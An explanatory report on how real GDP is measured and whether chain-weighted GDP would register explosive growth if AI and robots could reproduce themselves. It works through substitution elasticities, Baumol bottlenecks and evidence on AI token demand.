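# Whether measured GDP would still show explosive growth under self-reproducing AI and robot capital

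## How real GDP growth is calculated, and what self-reproducing capital would add to it

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a given period. Real GDP excludes the effect of price changes, so its growth rate measures how fast the quantities produced are growing. U.S. real GDP has grown an average of 3.1% a year since 1947, according to *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser.

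Robots and computers may one day build more robots and computers with little or no human labour. Their number could then double every year, or faster, for as long as materials and energy lasted. Real GDP could grow much more slowly, because its growth rate is an average over all the goods people buy, weighted by each good's share of spending. A product whose output grows very fast can therefore add little to GDP growth if people spend little on it. In a milder case, US computer output grew by 60% a year from 1996 to 1998, and the Federal Reserve economist Karl Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated that this added only 0.6 percentage points a year to GDP growth.

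### What GDP counts

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the American accounts. BEA's *Fundamental Concepts* (2019), a chapter of the agency's handbook, gives GDP as the sum of all spending on final goods and services:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Final goods are those that households consume, firms invest in, or governments and foreigners buy. Imports are subtracted from the total because these purchases include goods made abroad. A boom in AI spending can therefore raise a country's GDP by less than it raises firms' spending. In 2026 US companies bought much of their AI equipment from other countries, and according to Econbrowser, the net contribution to growth was more modest than the surge in investment.

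Intermediate goods are goods that producers use up in making something else. GDP excludes them to avoid counting the same value more than once. In BEA's example, the price of a car already includes the value of the tyres, and the price of the tyres includes the value of the rubber, so adding up all three sales would count the tyres twice and the rubber three times. In 2007, US gross output, which includes intermediate goods, was $26.2 trillion, while GDP was $14.5 trillion.

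When a carmaker buys a robot, the full price counts as investment in that year's GDP. The chips and steel inside it are not counted again, and its later work counts only through the value of the cars it helps to make. If the robot builds a second robot that the firm keeps, the second one also counts as investment even though it is never sold, because BEA includes what firms produce for their own use (special tools at engineering firms, for instance) and values it at the price of similar products or at cost. A household's subscription to an AI tutor counts as consumption, but an AI service that a hospital uses to write its letters is an intermediate input, so a thousandfold increase in that service would add to GDP only through what the hospital provides to patients.

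Statisticians first add all this up in current dollars, which gives nominal GDP, and then separate changes in quantities from changes in prices. If a robot's price halves while firms buy twice as many, nominal spending on robots stays the same and real spending doubles. Nominal and real growth are usually closer together for the whole economy. In the third quarter of 2026, US nominal GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2% and real GDP at 4.3%, with rising prices accounting for the difference (BEA, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026).

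### The growth formula

With a single good, quantity growth is a matter of counting. With many, someone has to decide how much a 10% rise in haircuts matters beside a 10% rise in steel, and national accountants use spending shares for this. The Epoch AI researcher Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, writes the rule for consumption goods, and the same rule serves for all final goods:

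g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ = Σ sᵢgᵢ

Here g is real growth, gᵢ is the growth rate of the quantity of good i, and sᵢ is good i's share of total spending, with the shares adding up to one. If a good takes 20% of spending, a 1% rise in its quantity adds 0.2 percentage points to g. The weights are spending shares because a price reflects what buyers would give up for one more unit, and buyers would pay about 0.2% of their total spending for that extra 1%.

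The economist Charles Jones (2002), in *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, describes an economy that makes only computers and oranges, where consumers always spend half their income on each. Computer output grows by 10% a year and orange output doesn't grow. Real GDP therefore grows by ½ × 10% + ½ × 0% = 5% a year, and that rate stays the same however many computers the economy makes.

The same calculation works with AI goods in place of computers. AI goods are goods and services produced mainly by AI and robots, including the machines themselves. Suppose their quantity doubles every year while everything else grows by 2%. The formula holds for growth at each instant, so the gains compound over the year. If spending shares stay constant, the results are as follows.

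| Share of spending on AI goods | Real GDP growth in a year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 25% | 20.7% |
| 36% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 42.8% |
| 90% | 87.0% |

If the output of AI goods doubled every year, they would need to account for more than a third of all spending to bring real GDP growth to 30%. Faster growth in AI output would only partly make up for a small share of spending. If AI goods made up 10% of spending and their output grew tenfold in a year, real GDP would grow by only 28%.

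Real GDP growth is an average of the growth in each good, weighted by its share of spending, so the shares matter only when goods grow at different rates. If robots made everything and the quantity of every good doubled, real GDP would double whatever the shares were. People who disagree about measured growth therefore largely disagree about which goods would grow more slowly and how much people would spend on them.

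### Updating the weights

Spending shares change over time, and statisticians have to choose which year's prices to use. BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023) gives an example of an economy that produces 10 apples at 20 cents and 30 oranges at 10 cents in the first year, then 20 apples at 25 cents and 20 oranges at 20 cents in the second. At first-year prices, the value of output rises from $5.00 to $6.00, or 20%. At second-year prices, it rises from $8.50 to $9.00, or 6%. Neither set of prices is more correct than the other, so BEA takes the geometric mean of the two results, √(1.200 × 1.059) = 1.127, for growth of 12.7%. This is called the Fisher index. BEA repeats the calculation for each pair of neighbouring years and multiplies the results into one series, which is called chain weighting. The IMF recommends the same method to national statisticians as the preferred measure of GDP growth.

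BEA stopped using fixed base-year prices in 1996 because the growth rate depended on which base year it chose. The goods whose output grows fastest are usually those whose prices fall most, so old prices give them far too much weight. Whelan calculated that US growth in 1998 was 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. A forecast of enormous growth "at today's prices" has the same distortion, because it values cheap future goods as though they were still expensive. Trammell thinks chained GDP is a poor guide to prosperity, but he still opposes returning to base-year weights. He points out that if someone turned the oceans into orange juice, a base-year index would show explosive growth even though the economy would not have exploded in any meaningful sense.

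### Gaining or losing spending share

When a good gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and whether they spend more or less on it overall depends on how much more they buy. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly the relative quantities people buy respond to relative prices. If σ is 2, a 1% fall in a good's relative price raises its relative quantity by about 2%. Here, goods are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one.

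Suppose an economy spends half its money on AI goods and half on live performances, and the price of AI goods falls by half relative to performances.

- With σ = 2, people buy four times as many AI goods relative to performances. Spending on AI goods becomes twice the spending on performances, and their share rises from 50% to 67%.
- With σ = 1, relative purchases double, which exactly offsets the lower price, and the share stays at 50%. Jones's computers and oranges behave this way.
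- With σ = 0.5, relative purchases rise by only 41%, and the share drops to 41%.

One halving of the relative price of AI goods changes their share of spending little. After ten halvings, AI goods are about a thousand times cheaper relative to live performances, and their share is 99.9% with σ = 2 but 3% with σ = 0.5, even though the technology has advanced equally far in both cases. With σ = 2, nearly all of GDP now grows as fast as the output of AI goods. With σ = 0.5, AI goods have lost most of their weight in GDP just as their quantity took off, so growth depends on live performances.

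Price declines of this kind have sometimes accompanied a rising share of spending. Whelan found that information-processing equipment rose from 22% of US business spending on equipment in 1970 to 34% in 1998, after decades of steep price declines. This evidence covers only one category of investment goods and does not show how households would divide their spending among goods that hardly exist yet.

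### When the order of events does not matter

Under chain weighting, unlike under fixed prices, total growth might depend on which goods grow first, because the growth of one good can change the spending share of another. Two economies that started with the same goods as each other and ended with the same goods as each other could then have different growth rates, and real GDP would not measure any definite quantity.

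According to Trammell, this cannot happen if everyone has the same homothetic preferences. People with such preferences who face the same prices split their budgets across goods in the same proportions, however rich they are. A billionaire and a labourer would both spend, say, 4% on rice.

If the condition holds, chained real consumption tracks a single consistent quantity, which can be thought of as the size of the basket of goods as its buyers value it. Buyers adjust their purchases until relative prices match the relative values they place on one more unit of each good. So when a good's quantity grows, its growth rate times its spending share gives the proportional improvement in the basket. With homothetic preferences, the basket can be given a score that doubles when every quantity doubles. The quantities of the goods, each multiplied by the value of one more unit, then add up to the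 basket's score, so share-weighted growth equals the growth of that score. The score depends only on what the basket holds now, not on how its contents changed over time.

Some numbers make this easier to see. Let two goods start with equal shares and a σ of 0.5, and suppose that over time the quantity of good A doubles and that of good B triples. If A grows first, real consumption rises by 33% and then, with B, by another 80%. If B grows first, the steps are 50% and 60%. The individual steps differ because each good's growth shifts the other's share, yet both routes end at 2.4 times the starting level. (This assumes that the weights update continuously. Yearly updating comes close so long as quantities do not jump too far within a year.)

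The result concerns consumption, and Trammell extends it to GDP by defining real GDP as the real consumption an economy could have if it saved nothing. BEA instead adds in investment goods at their own prices. The condition also doesn't hold for real people. In Trammell's example, Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than someone who is starving. Most growth models assume the condition anyway, and Trammell thinks this hides the effect of new goods in particular.

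### Machines that make machines

Ordinary capital already helps to produce more capital. A machine tool cuts parts for other machine tools, but the plant also needs people to run it, and they can't be manufactured. Self-reproducing capital means robots, computers and factories that can produce more of themselves with little or no human labour. Full automation goes further and means that machines can do every productive task that people do. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), a review of the main arguments on both sides, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu describe AI in this role as an accumulable substitute for labour, meaning that an economy could enlarge its workforce by reinvesting its output, as it now does with buildings and equipment.

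Trammell considers robots that can produce everything, including new robots. If their owners keep putting a constant fraction of output into building more, the stock of robots grows exponentially even without further advances in technology, and in a homothetic world real GDP grows at the same rate. He notes that octopuses can multiply by 250,000 in a year when natural resources allow, and takes this as a lower bound on how fast machines might eventually reproduce. The comparison shows that fast reproduction is biologically possible, but not how soon a robot industry could approach that rate or what people would buy once it did.

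In these debates, "explosive growth" means real output growing by 30% a year or more, about ten times the recent world rate. Erdil and Besiroglu require a year's gross world product, the GDP of the whole world, to exceed 130% of its highest earlier level, so that a quick rebound after a disaster does not count. They follow the researcher Tom Davidson, who used a 30% threshold in 2021. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in a little over two and a half years and grows about 700-fold in 25 years. At its postwar average rate, the US economy takes more than 22 years to double.

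A claim that AI will cause explosive growth can refer to physical output, perfectly measured GDP or published GDP, and it can be true of one but not another.

Physical output is measured in quantities such as the number of robots, tonnes of steel and amount of computation. It explodes if the machines multiply fast enough, regardless of spending shares. Perfectly measured GDP is the figure we would get if we knew every price and quantity at every moment, including what each new product was worth to its buyers on the day it appeared. Its growth can stay moderate while physical output explodes, for example if AI goods double every year but account for only 1% of spending.

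Statistical offices calculate published GDP by sampling prices and quantities at intervals, and they leave out home cooking. They also judge how much better this year's computer is than last year's, often by hedonic adjustment, which corrects a price index for changes in a product's quality. Trammell treats these shortfalls as mere measurement issues because better data could in principle fix them. Better data would not fix the problem that arises when preferences are not common and homothetic, which affects perfectly measured GDP as much as published GDP. Forecasters do not all mean the same figure when they refer to GDP. Erdil and Besiroglu mean the figure that statistical agencies produce, provided the agencies work under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies, with adequate sampling and proper inclusion of new products.

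The choice of index can determine whether an economy's measured growth passes the 30% threshold. In the earlier case, AI goods take a constant 10% of spending and increase tenfold in a year while everything else grows by 2%. Continuous weighting gives growth of 28%, while a Fisher index that compares only the first year with the second gives 47%.

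## How slow-growing sectors can come to set the growth rate

The last example held AI goods at a constant 10% of spending. If AI goods and other goods are complements, that share falls as AI goods become more plentiful, and real GDP growth drifts towards the growth rate of the goods and services whose output robots are slowest to increase. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, build on the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of GDP, while services that improve slowly take up more of it. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease because the slow sectors keep getting more expensive relative to everything else.

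### How quickly the share falls

With σ = 0.5, buyers will absorb 1% more AI goods, relative to other goods, only if the relative price falls by about 2%. Relative spending on AI goods then drops by about 1%. For any σ, the required price fall is 1/σ percent. If good 1 is AI goods and good 2 is everything else, their spending shares change as follows:

growth of (s₁/s₂) = −[(1 − σ)/σ] × (g₁ − g₂)

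With σ = 0.5, the spending ratio falls exactly as fast as the quantity ratio rises. With σ = 0.3, it falls more than twice as fast.

Suppose AI goods initially account for half of all spending, σ is 0.5, and the output of AI goods doubles every year while the output of other goods grows by 2% a year.

| Year | AI goods' share of spending at year's end | Real GDP growth in the year |
|---|---|---|
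| 1 | 34% | 35% |
| 2 | 21% | 22% |
| 3 | 12% | 13% |
| 5 | 3% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.1% |

GDP growth exceeds 30% only in the first year. After ten years, the economy produces about a thousand times as many AI goods as at the start, and real GDP is 2.4 times as high. Faster progress would raise growth at first, but growth would also slow sooner. If AI output grew tenfold every year instead of doubling, GDP would grow 85% in the first year, 11% in the second and 3% in the third.

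Growth in this example settles at 2% only because the slow goods grow at 2%. If they grew by 20% a year, GDP growth would settle at 20%. The argument therefore depends on there being a good that robots can't multiply quickly and that people won't give up in exchange for more of something else.

### Corn and computers

Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, used this reasoning against the 2021 report in which Tom Davidson set his 30% threshold. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. Productivity of that kind has made corn very cheap, and agriculture has fallen from about half of GDP to a couple of percent. Jones thinks the same has happened with computing. The amount of computation a dollar buys has risen by more than 30% a year, yet US productivity growth has if anything slowed. Spending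 has moved to things that improve slowly, such as generating electricity, travelling across town and mending broken limbs.

Corn is weaker evidence for a low σ than it looks. A family whose income doubles doesn't eat twice as much, so farming's share of spending would have fallen as people got richer even if food prices had stayed the same. Aghion and colleagues also allow for this effect. The history of farming shows that a sector can be transformed and nearly vanish from GDP, but not how much of the decline came from falling prices alone.

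Computers are a better test, since few people would say that demand for computing has been satisfied. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that the share of US business income going to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. Whelan's figures, which show information-processing equipment gaining share, stop in 1998, close to the peak of the boom. The two series measure different things, but together they suggest that a good can gain share for decades as it gets cheaper and then start to lose it.

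Benjamin Jones's second objection would apply even if machines could do every task. Automating a task doesn't always let the economy produce more of what people want from it. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but a thousand times more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster, and the extra traffic might slow everyone down. Raising output would require someone to invent a faster way to travel. Jones makes the same point about restaurant meals and broken bones.

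Davidson replied that the world economy could grow enormously without any new kind of product. Average output per person was about $10,000 a year, while some people consumed more than $1 million. If AI let everyone consume that much within 18 years, world output would rise a hundredfold, or roughly 30% a year. He accepted that Baumol effects would eventually reduce the weight of AI services in GDP but expected very large gains first, because top-quality expertise is so scarce today.

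Davidson's comparison assumes that robots can supply what rich people buy. Millionaires spend part of their budgets on other people's time and on sought-after locations, and robots may be unable to provide a hundred times more of either. But he is right that the size of the gain before the slowdown matters, and we can calculate it for a given σ.

### How large the gain can be

The share formula above can be rearranged into a relation between total growth, g, and the spending share of the slow goods, s₂:

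g − g₂ = [σ/(1 − σ)] × growth of s₂

When σ is below one, real consumption can grow faster than the quantity of slow goods only while their share of spending is rising. That share can't exceed 100%, which limits the total gain even if AI goods become free and unlimited. In the ten-year example, σ was 0.5 and the slow goods' share started at 50%, so the share could at most double, and so could real consumption relative to the quantity of slow goods.

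More generally, suppose goods with an initial spending share s become free, while the quantity of everything else stays the same. Real consumption then rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

This leaves out the workers, buildings and equipment that used to make the free goods. If all of them can move into the slow sectors and are just as useful there, the output of slow goods also rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Multiplying the two gains gives a higher ceiling:

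(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

The difference between the two versions is large.

| Initial share of goods that become free | σ = 0.5, resources stay put | σ = 0.5, resources move | σ = 0.3, resources stay put | σ = 0.3, resources move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |

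Jones and Tonetti use the first version to show that even a spectacular advance might raise GDP only a little. Software is about 2% of US GDP. If machines became infinitely productive at all the work that software now does, GDP would rise by about 2% with σ = 0.5, and by less with σ = 0.3, the value they prefer. If AI did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than a fifth with σ = 0.3.

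These calculations assume that displaced workers stay idle. If all the resources once used for cognitive work could move to the remaining two-thirds of the economy at full value, GDP would rise by 78%. Many analysts who became electricians would be less productive, at least at first, so the true gain probably lies between these two cases. Even 78% would be a one-time gain, about equal to two decades of ordinary US growth.

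Both ceilings also assume that σ stays constant as AI goods become more abundant. If AI goods became easier to substitute for other things as they got cheaper, and this pushed σ above one, there would be no ceiling.

### How quickly the gain arrives

A ceiling on the total gain doesn't limit how fast the economy reaches it, and Erdil and Besiroglu base their reply to the bottleneck argument on this point. Economists distinguish a growth effect, which changes the growth rate for a long time, from a level effect, which raises output once. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that a big enough level effect that happened within a short enough period would itself count as explosive growth.

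Their model divides production into many equally important tasks, a fraction f of which machines can't do cheaply. Resources move freely to those tasks, so output rises by a factor of f^(−1/(1−σ)), the higher of the two ceilings above. With f = 10% and σ = 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. That rise averages 36% a year if it takes 15 years and 10% a year if it takes 50. Growth of 30% a year could last up to 17 years under a hundredfold ceiling and about five under a fourfold one.

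They take their range for σ, 0.45 to 0.87, from research on how readily US firms substitute capital for labour. They say values below about a third would prevent massive gains, but consider such values implausibly low. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, just below that threshold. They argue that estimates of substitution between capital and labour overstate σ because they partly reflect firms handing more tasks to machines, so substitution must be harder when the division of tasks is fixed. They also cite a literature survey that puts the average estimate for capital and labour at 0.3.

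The value of σ may matter less than this dispute suggests. With σ = 0.3 and 90% of tasks automated, output could still rise 27-fold if resources moved freely, enough for 12 years of 30% annual growth. If machines could do only half the tasks, the same σ would allow less than four years of such growth. Neither side's estimates measure how readily households would swap AI goods for other final goods, which sets the spending shares in GDP.

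Erdil and Besiroglu list three weaknesses in this argument. First, they treat AI as infinitely productive at every task it takes over. If it added only nine times the existing effort to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. By their estimate, the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US labour force. Second, nobody knows f, and they see no reason within the model why it should be below 25%. At 25%, the hundredfold gain would fall to 16-fold. Third, the gain could take too long to arrive. They consider this argument less robust than their others for explosive growth, and offer it as a worst case in which people still do essential work.

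### When the bottleneck itself shrinks

The ceiling stays fixed only as long as the list of slow goods does. Aghion and colleagues model an economy that keeps shortening the list. Capital makes the automated goods, labour makes the rest, and all the goods are complements. If β is the automated fraction of goods, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, then

spending on automated goods ÷ spending on other goods = [β/(1 − β)]^(1/σ) × (K/L)^(−(1−σ)/σ)

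The second factor is the loss of share described earlier. More machines per worker make automated goods cheaper, and people spend less on them. The first factor has the opposite effect, because each newly automated good adds its spending to the automated side. With σ = 0.5, raising β from 50% to 90% multiplies the spending ratio by 81, enough to offset an 81-fold rise in machines per worker.

Aghion and colleagues show that these forces can balance. If the economy each year automates a constant fraction of the goods that still need labour, growth can be steady. Automated goods then settle at about a third of GDP and labour earns the other two-thirds, even as the share of goods that need labour falls towards zero. So an economy could have automated 99% of its goods and still grow at an ordinary rate, provided that the last 1% shrank slowly enough.

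Under the ceiling formula, each 1% cut in the fraction of tasks not yet automated raises the ceiling by roughly 1/(1 − σ) percent, or 1.4% with σ = 0.3. To raise the ceiling by 30% a year, the economy would have to automate about 17% of the remaining tasks every year and build machines fast enough to do them. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US private business has automated about 1.7% of its remaining tasks a year since 1950. The rate in the computer industry has been 4.2%.

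To get these figures, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines had taken over each one. The results depend heavily on its answers. Those answers imply that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, but if the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. With the original figures, they calculate that if US business had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving its existing machines, 87% of its later productivity growth would have disappeared, because better machines soon stop helping much unless they also take over new work.

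In the weak-links model, the slow parts are tasks inside production, while Baumol's argument is usually about final goods. The mathematics is the same, but the physical outcome differs. A slow task limits output of the finished product. When a final good such as live theatre is slow, output of robots or steel can still grow explosively, but their weight in GDP falls.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, letting new ideas speed up automation and automation speed up the search for ideas. In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of US business. Growth rises slowly to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need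 people. The model no longer describes anything real when income becomes infinite, but growth passes 30% before that point. Charles Jones's slides for a talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), give newer results from the same model, with growth of 13% by 2040 in the fast case.

In the slow simulation, growth is almost the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or a few tasks stay with people for good. After that, it explodes in the first case and falls towards 0.5% a year in the second. Decades of ordinary growth would therefore be little evidence of which of the two was coming. Charles Jones's working paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) concludes that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

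Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to how seriously each group takes these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that the disagreement is about timing. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for decades, such as sitting up with a confused dementia patient or rewiring an old building. The blogger expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030, and argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. He also notes that the industry data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

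Timing matters a great deal, since automating ten times faster would be enough to produce explosive growth in the calculation above. But σ would still matter if the remaining weak links were energy or land, and the blogger himself expects energy to limit growth after 2030. He adds that an expanding robot industry won't need the jobs robots can't do, which might include dementia care or sport. That may be true of physical output. But GDP weights dementia care by what people spend on it, so even if the robot industry doubled every year without any nurses, nursing could take a growing share of household budgets and hold down measured growth.

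### Whether GDP would look smooth

John Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, goes further, arguing that real GDP would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI, because statisticians would calculate it at post-jump prices and the jump would leave some goods unaffected. In his view, real GDP mostly tracks production of the goods that technology has changed least. The price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of perhaps a trillion since 1960, yet US real GDP has grown only about sixfold.

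His example has two goods, apples and brass. People first buy three units of each at $1 a unit. Then a new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and they buy 15 units of brass and the same three units of apples. At the old prices, output triples from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it rises 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50.

BEA's Fisher index would instead record growth of 102%. GDP would double in the year of the breakthrough, so growth would not be smooth. Later falls in the price of brass would not erase that growth, because under chain weighting they reduce brass's weight only in later years. If brass went through the same change every year, growth under continuous weighting would spike to 95% in the first year, then fade to 53%, 28% and 14% over the next three.

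Wentworth knows that BEA no longer uses fixed prices, but he thinks much the same lesson holds under chaining over long periods. He grants that a dramatic advance in one sector can raise chained growth for a few years before that sector's weight shrinks. He also believed that most countries still used fixed prices, but a reader reviewing the essay noted that nearly all OECD countries have adopted chaining.

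His claim holds up much better when the revolution is narrow. If brass began with 1% of spending instead of half, free and unlimited brass would raise real GDP by only 2.4% in total, too little to notice on a chart. The computer revolution was closer to this case, so the smoothness of past GDP is weak evidence that technology advanced smoothly. But if AI quickly took over the production of goods that make up half of spending or more, chained GDP would show the jump unless σ was very low. A jump could disappear from the figures if it affected only a small share of spending, or if its effects took decades to spread.

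Wentworth prefers to value output at old prices. He thinks GDP at 1960 prices is the right figure for judging how strange today's world would look to someone from 1960, to whom a laptop and a smartphone would have been worth a fortune. Trammell's example of an ocean of orange juice is an objection to this kind of index. Wentworth himself points out a practical difficulty, which is that nobody can say what a smartphone would have cost in 1960. After readers responded, he added that GDP at old prices wouldn't be a good measure of how much better off people are, since price is often a poor guide to value.

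## When spending on AI goods rises as they get cheaper

The slowdown in the previous section requires σ between AI goods and everything else to be below one. If it is above one, people spend a growing share of their money on AI goods as these get cheaper, and real GDP growth climbs towards the growth rate of AI output. By the share formula given earlier, the ratio of spending on AI goods to spending on other goods grows half as fast as the ratio of their quantities if σ is 2, and stays constant if σ is 1.

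Suppose AI goods start with 10% of spending, their output doubles every year and the output of everything else grows by 2% a year.

| Year | AI share at year's end, σ = 0.5 | AI share, σ = 1 | AI share, σ = 2 | GDP growth in the year, σ = 0.5 | GDP growth, σ = 1 | GDP growth, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 13% | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 10% | 23% | 3% | 9% | 17% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 10% | 46% | 2% | 9% | 35% |
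| 10 | 0.01% | 10% | 76% | 2% | 9% | 67% |

AI output rises about a thousandfold over the ten years in all three cases. Real GDP ends up 1.4 times its starting level with σ = 0.5, 2.4 times with σ = 1 and almost 18 times with σ = 2. The three economies are hard to tell apart in the first year, when growth ranges from 7% to 10%.

If σ is only slightly above one, GDP growth rises very slowly. With σ = 1.2, GDP growth in this example doesn't pass 30% until the fifteenth year, after AI output has risen more than 16,000-fold. Consumer demand alone can produce explosive growth only if σ is well above one or stays above one over an enormous range of output.

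### A cheaper tutor or a smaller house

People can substitute AI goods for other things within a category, as when a family replaces a human tutor with an AI tutor, or across categories, as when a family buys more tutoring and accepts a smaller house. Substituting within a category is usually much easier because the two tutors do the same job, while tutoring and housing meet different needs.

Suppose tutoring takes 10% of all spending, and AI tutors take a tenth of that. The output of AI tutoring doubles every year, while human tutoring and everything else stay constant. Suppose also that σ is 4 between AI and human tutoring and 0.5 between tutoring and other goods. AI's share of the tutoring budget then rises from 10% to 47% in four years and to 95% in ten. But tutoring as a whole gets cheaper, and families won't give up much housing to get more of it, so its share of total spending falls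 to 5% after four years and 0.2% after ten. AI tutoring's share of all spending therefore rises from 1% to 2.4% in the first four years, then falls to 0.2% by year ten. Someone who looked only at the first four years and saw spending on AI tutoring rise as its price fell might wrongly conclude that σ between AI goods and everything else was above one.

Now suppose the same takeover happens in every category at the same pace, so that robots also build the houses and cook the meals. No category becomes cheaper relative to the others, and each category's share of spending stays the same. GDP growth rises from 9% in the first year to 92% in the tenth, even though σ across categories is still only 0.5.

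Tutoring was a bottleneck sector while only people could tutor. Once households accept the AI version, it becomes an AI sector and grows as fast as the machines do. Measured growth can therefore explode even if no one prefers tutoring to housing, as long as people accept machine-made versions of nearly everything they buy. That is a demanding condition. If goods making up 5% of spending had no acceptable machine-made version, then with a σ of 0.5 across categories, total output could rise at most 20-fold relative to the output of those goods.

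### Cloth, steel and cars

Growth economists usually assume that broad sectors are complements. In his exchange with Benjamin Jones, Davidson called a σ of two-thirds a standard value and calculated that output would quadruple if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Jones had put the gain at only 50%, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.37. Both values of σ are modelling assumptions about tasks in production, not estimates of household demand.

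Another economist who reviewed Davidson's report expected the goods to be complements because manufacturing's share of output has shrunk. People who can afford several refrigerators buy one and spend the rest of their money on things like a holiday, surgery or a class. As with corn, rising incomes explain part of that shift, so it doesn't determine σ.

Individual industries have gone through both phases. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) studied two centuries of data on the US textile, steel and car industries. Manufacturing jobs grew along with productivity for a century or more before productivity gains began to bring job losses. Bessen attributes the change to demand, which was highly elastic at first and later became satiated.

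His evidence on jobs bears on spending shares because both depend on how much sales grow when prices fall. If cloth output per worker doubles and mills pass the whole gain on to customers, the price of cloth halves. The mills then need more workers only if they sell more than twice as much cloth, which means customers spend more on cloth in total. A century of rising employment therefore suggests that cheaper goods attracted more spending for a long period. It isn't proof, because growing populations and incomes would have raised sales even at constant prices.

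Trammell described a similar pattern in an interview with Epoch AI. A new good starts with almost no share of GDP because it is expensive and scarce. As its price falls, purchases rise faster than the price drops, so its share grows. Eventually people have about as much as they want, and the share shrinks, as it has for food. He called this pattern a hump but had no figures for how high or long a typical one is.

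Measured growth depends heavily on how long spending keeps rising as AI goods get cheaper. In the example with σ = 2, suppose demand becomes satiated after six years, when AI output has risen 64-fold, and σ drops to 0.5. Explosive GDP growth then lasts two years, at 35% in the sixth year and 31% in the seventh, before growth falls to 20% and 12% in the next two. After ten years, GDP is about six times its starting level instead of almost 18 times.

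### What buyers of AI do when prices fall

Companies that sell language models charge mostly by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, although prices for flagship models show no clear decline.

Market data can reveal the own-price elasticity, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Spending rises as a good gets cheaper if this elasticity is above one. For a buyer with a fixed budget and a constant σ, it equals

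σ(1 − s) + s

where s is the good's share of the budget. It is above one exactly when σ is, and for a good with a small share the two are almost equal.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how usage responds to price, using daily data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Better models cost more and also attract more users, which hides the effect of price, so the paper compares companies selling the same open-source model on the same day. Across 32,539 observations, a price 1% lower went with about 1.11% more tokens. At that rate, a seller that halved its price would gain about 8% in revenue. The margin of error includes values below 1%, at which a price cut would reduce revenue.

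When one seller cuts its price, some of its extra customers would come from other companies selling the identical model, so total demand must respond less to price than demand for any one seller's tokens does. Demirer and colleagues conclude that cheaper tokens probably don't raise total spending in the short run. They leave open whether they do in the long run, because firms take time to work out what to use AI for, and the number of tokens sold has grown enormously each year.

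*State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, compares different models and reports a far weaker response to price. A 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. The comparison doesn't correct for quality, so it can't distinguish people who ignore price from people who pay more for a better model. The report also describes cheap, capable models that developers began using for many more tasks once the price dropped.

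A sale in the summer of 2026 produced a much bigger response. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of OpenAI's Terra model rose 5.6-fold with a discount that reached 60%, and use of its Luna model rose 13.8-fold with one that reached 90%. At the largest discounts, spending would have been about 2.2 times its earlier level for Terra and 1.4 times for Luna, which implies elasticities of roughly 1.9 and 1.1. Use of Sol, a sister model that stayed at full price, rose by only 11%.

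These numbers overstate the demand for AI in general. OpenAI had launched all three models less than three weeks before the sale, and developers may still have been discovering the cheaper two. Terra and Luna together gained 7.1 percentage points of OpenRouter's traffic, while models from other companies lost 5.3 points. Switching from one AI model to another doesn't show how much of other goods people would give up for cheaper AI. But use of most rivals' models still rose during the sale, so some of the demand may have been new.

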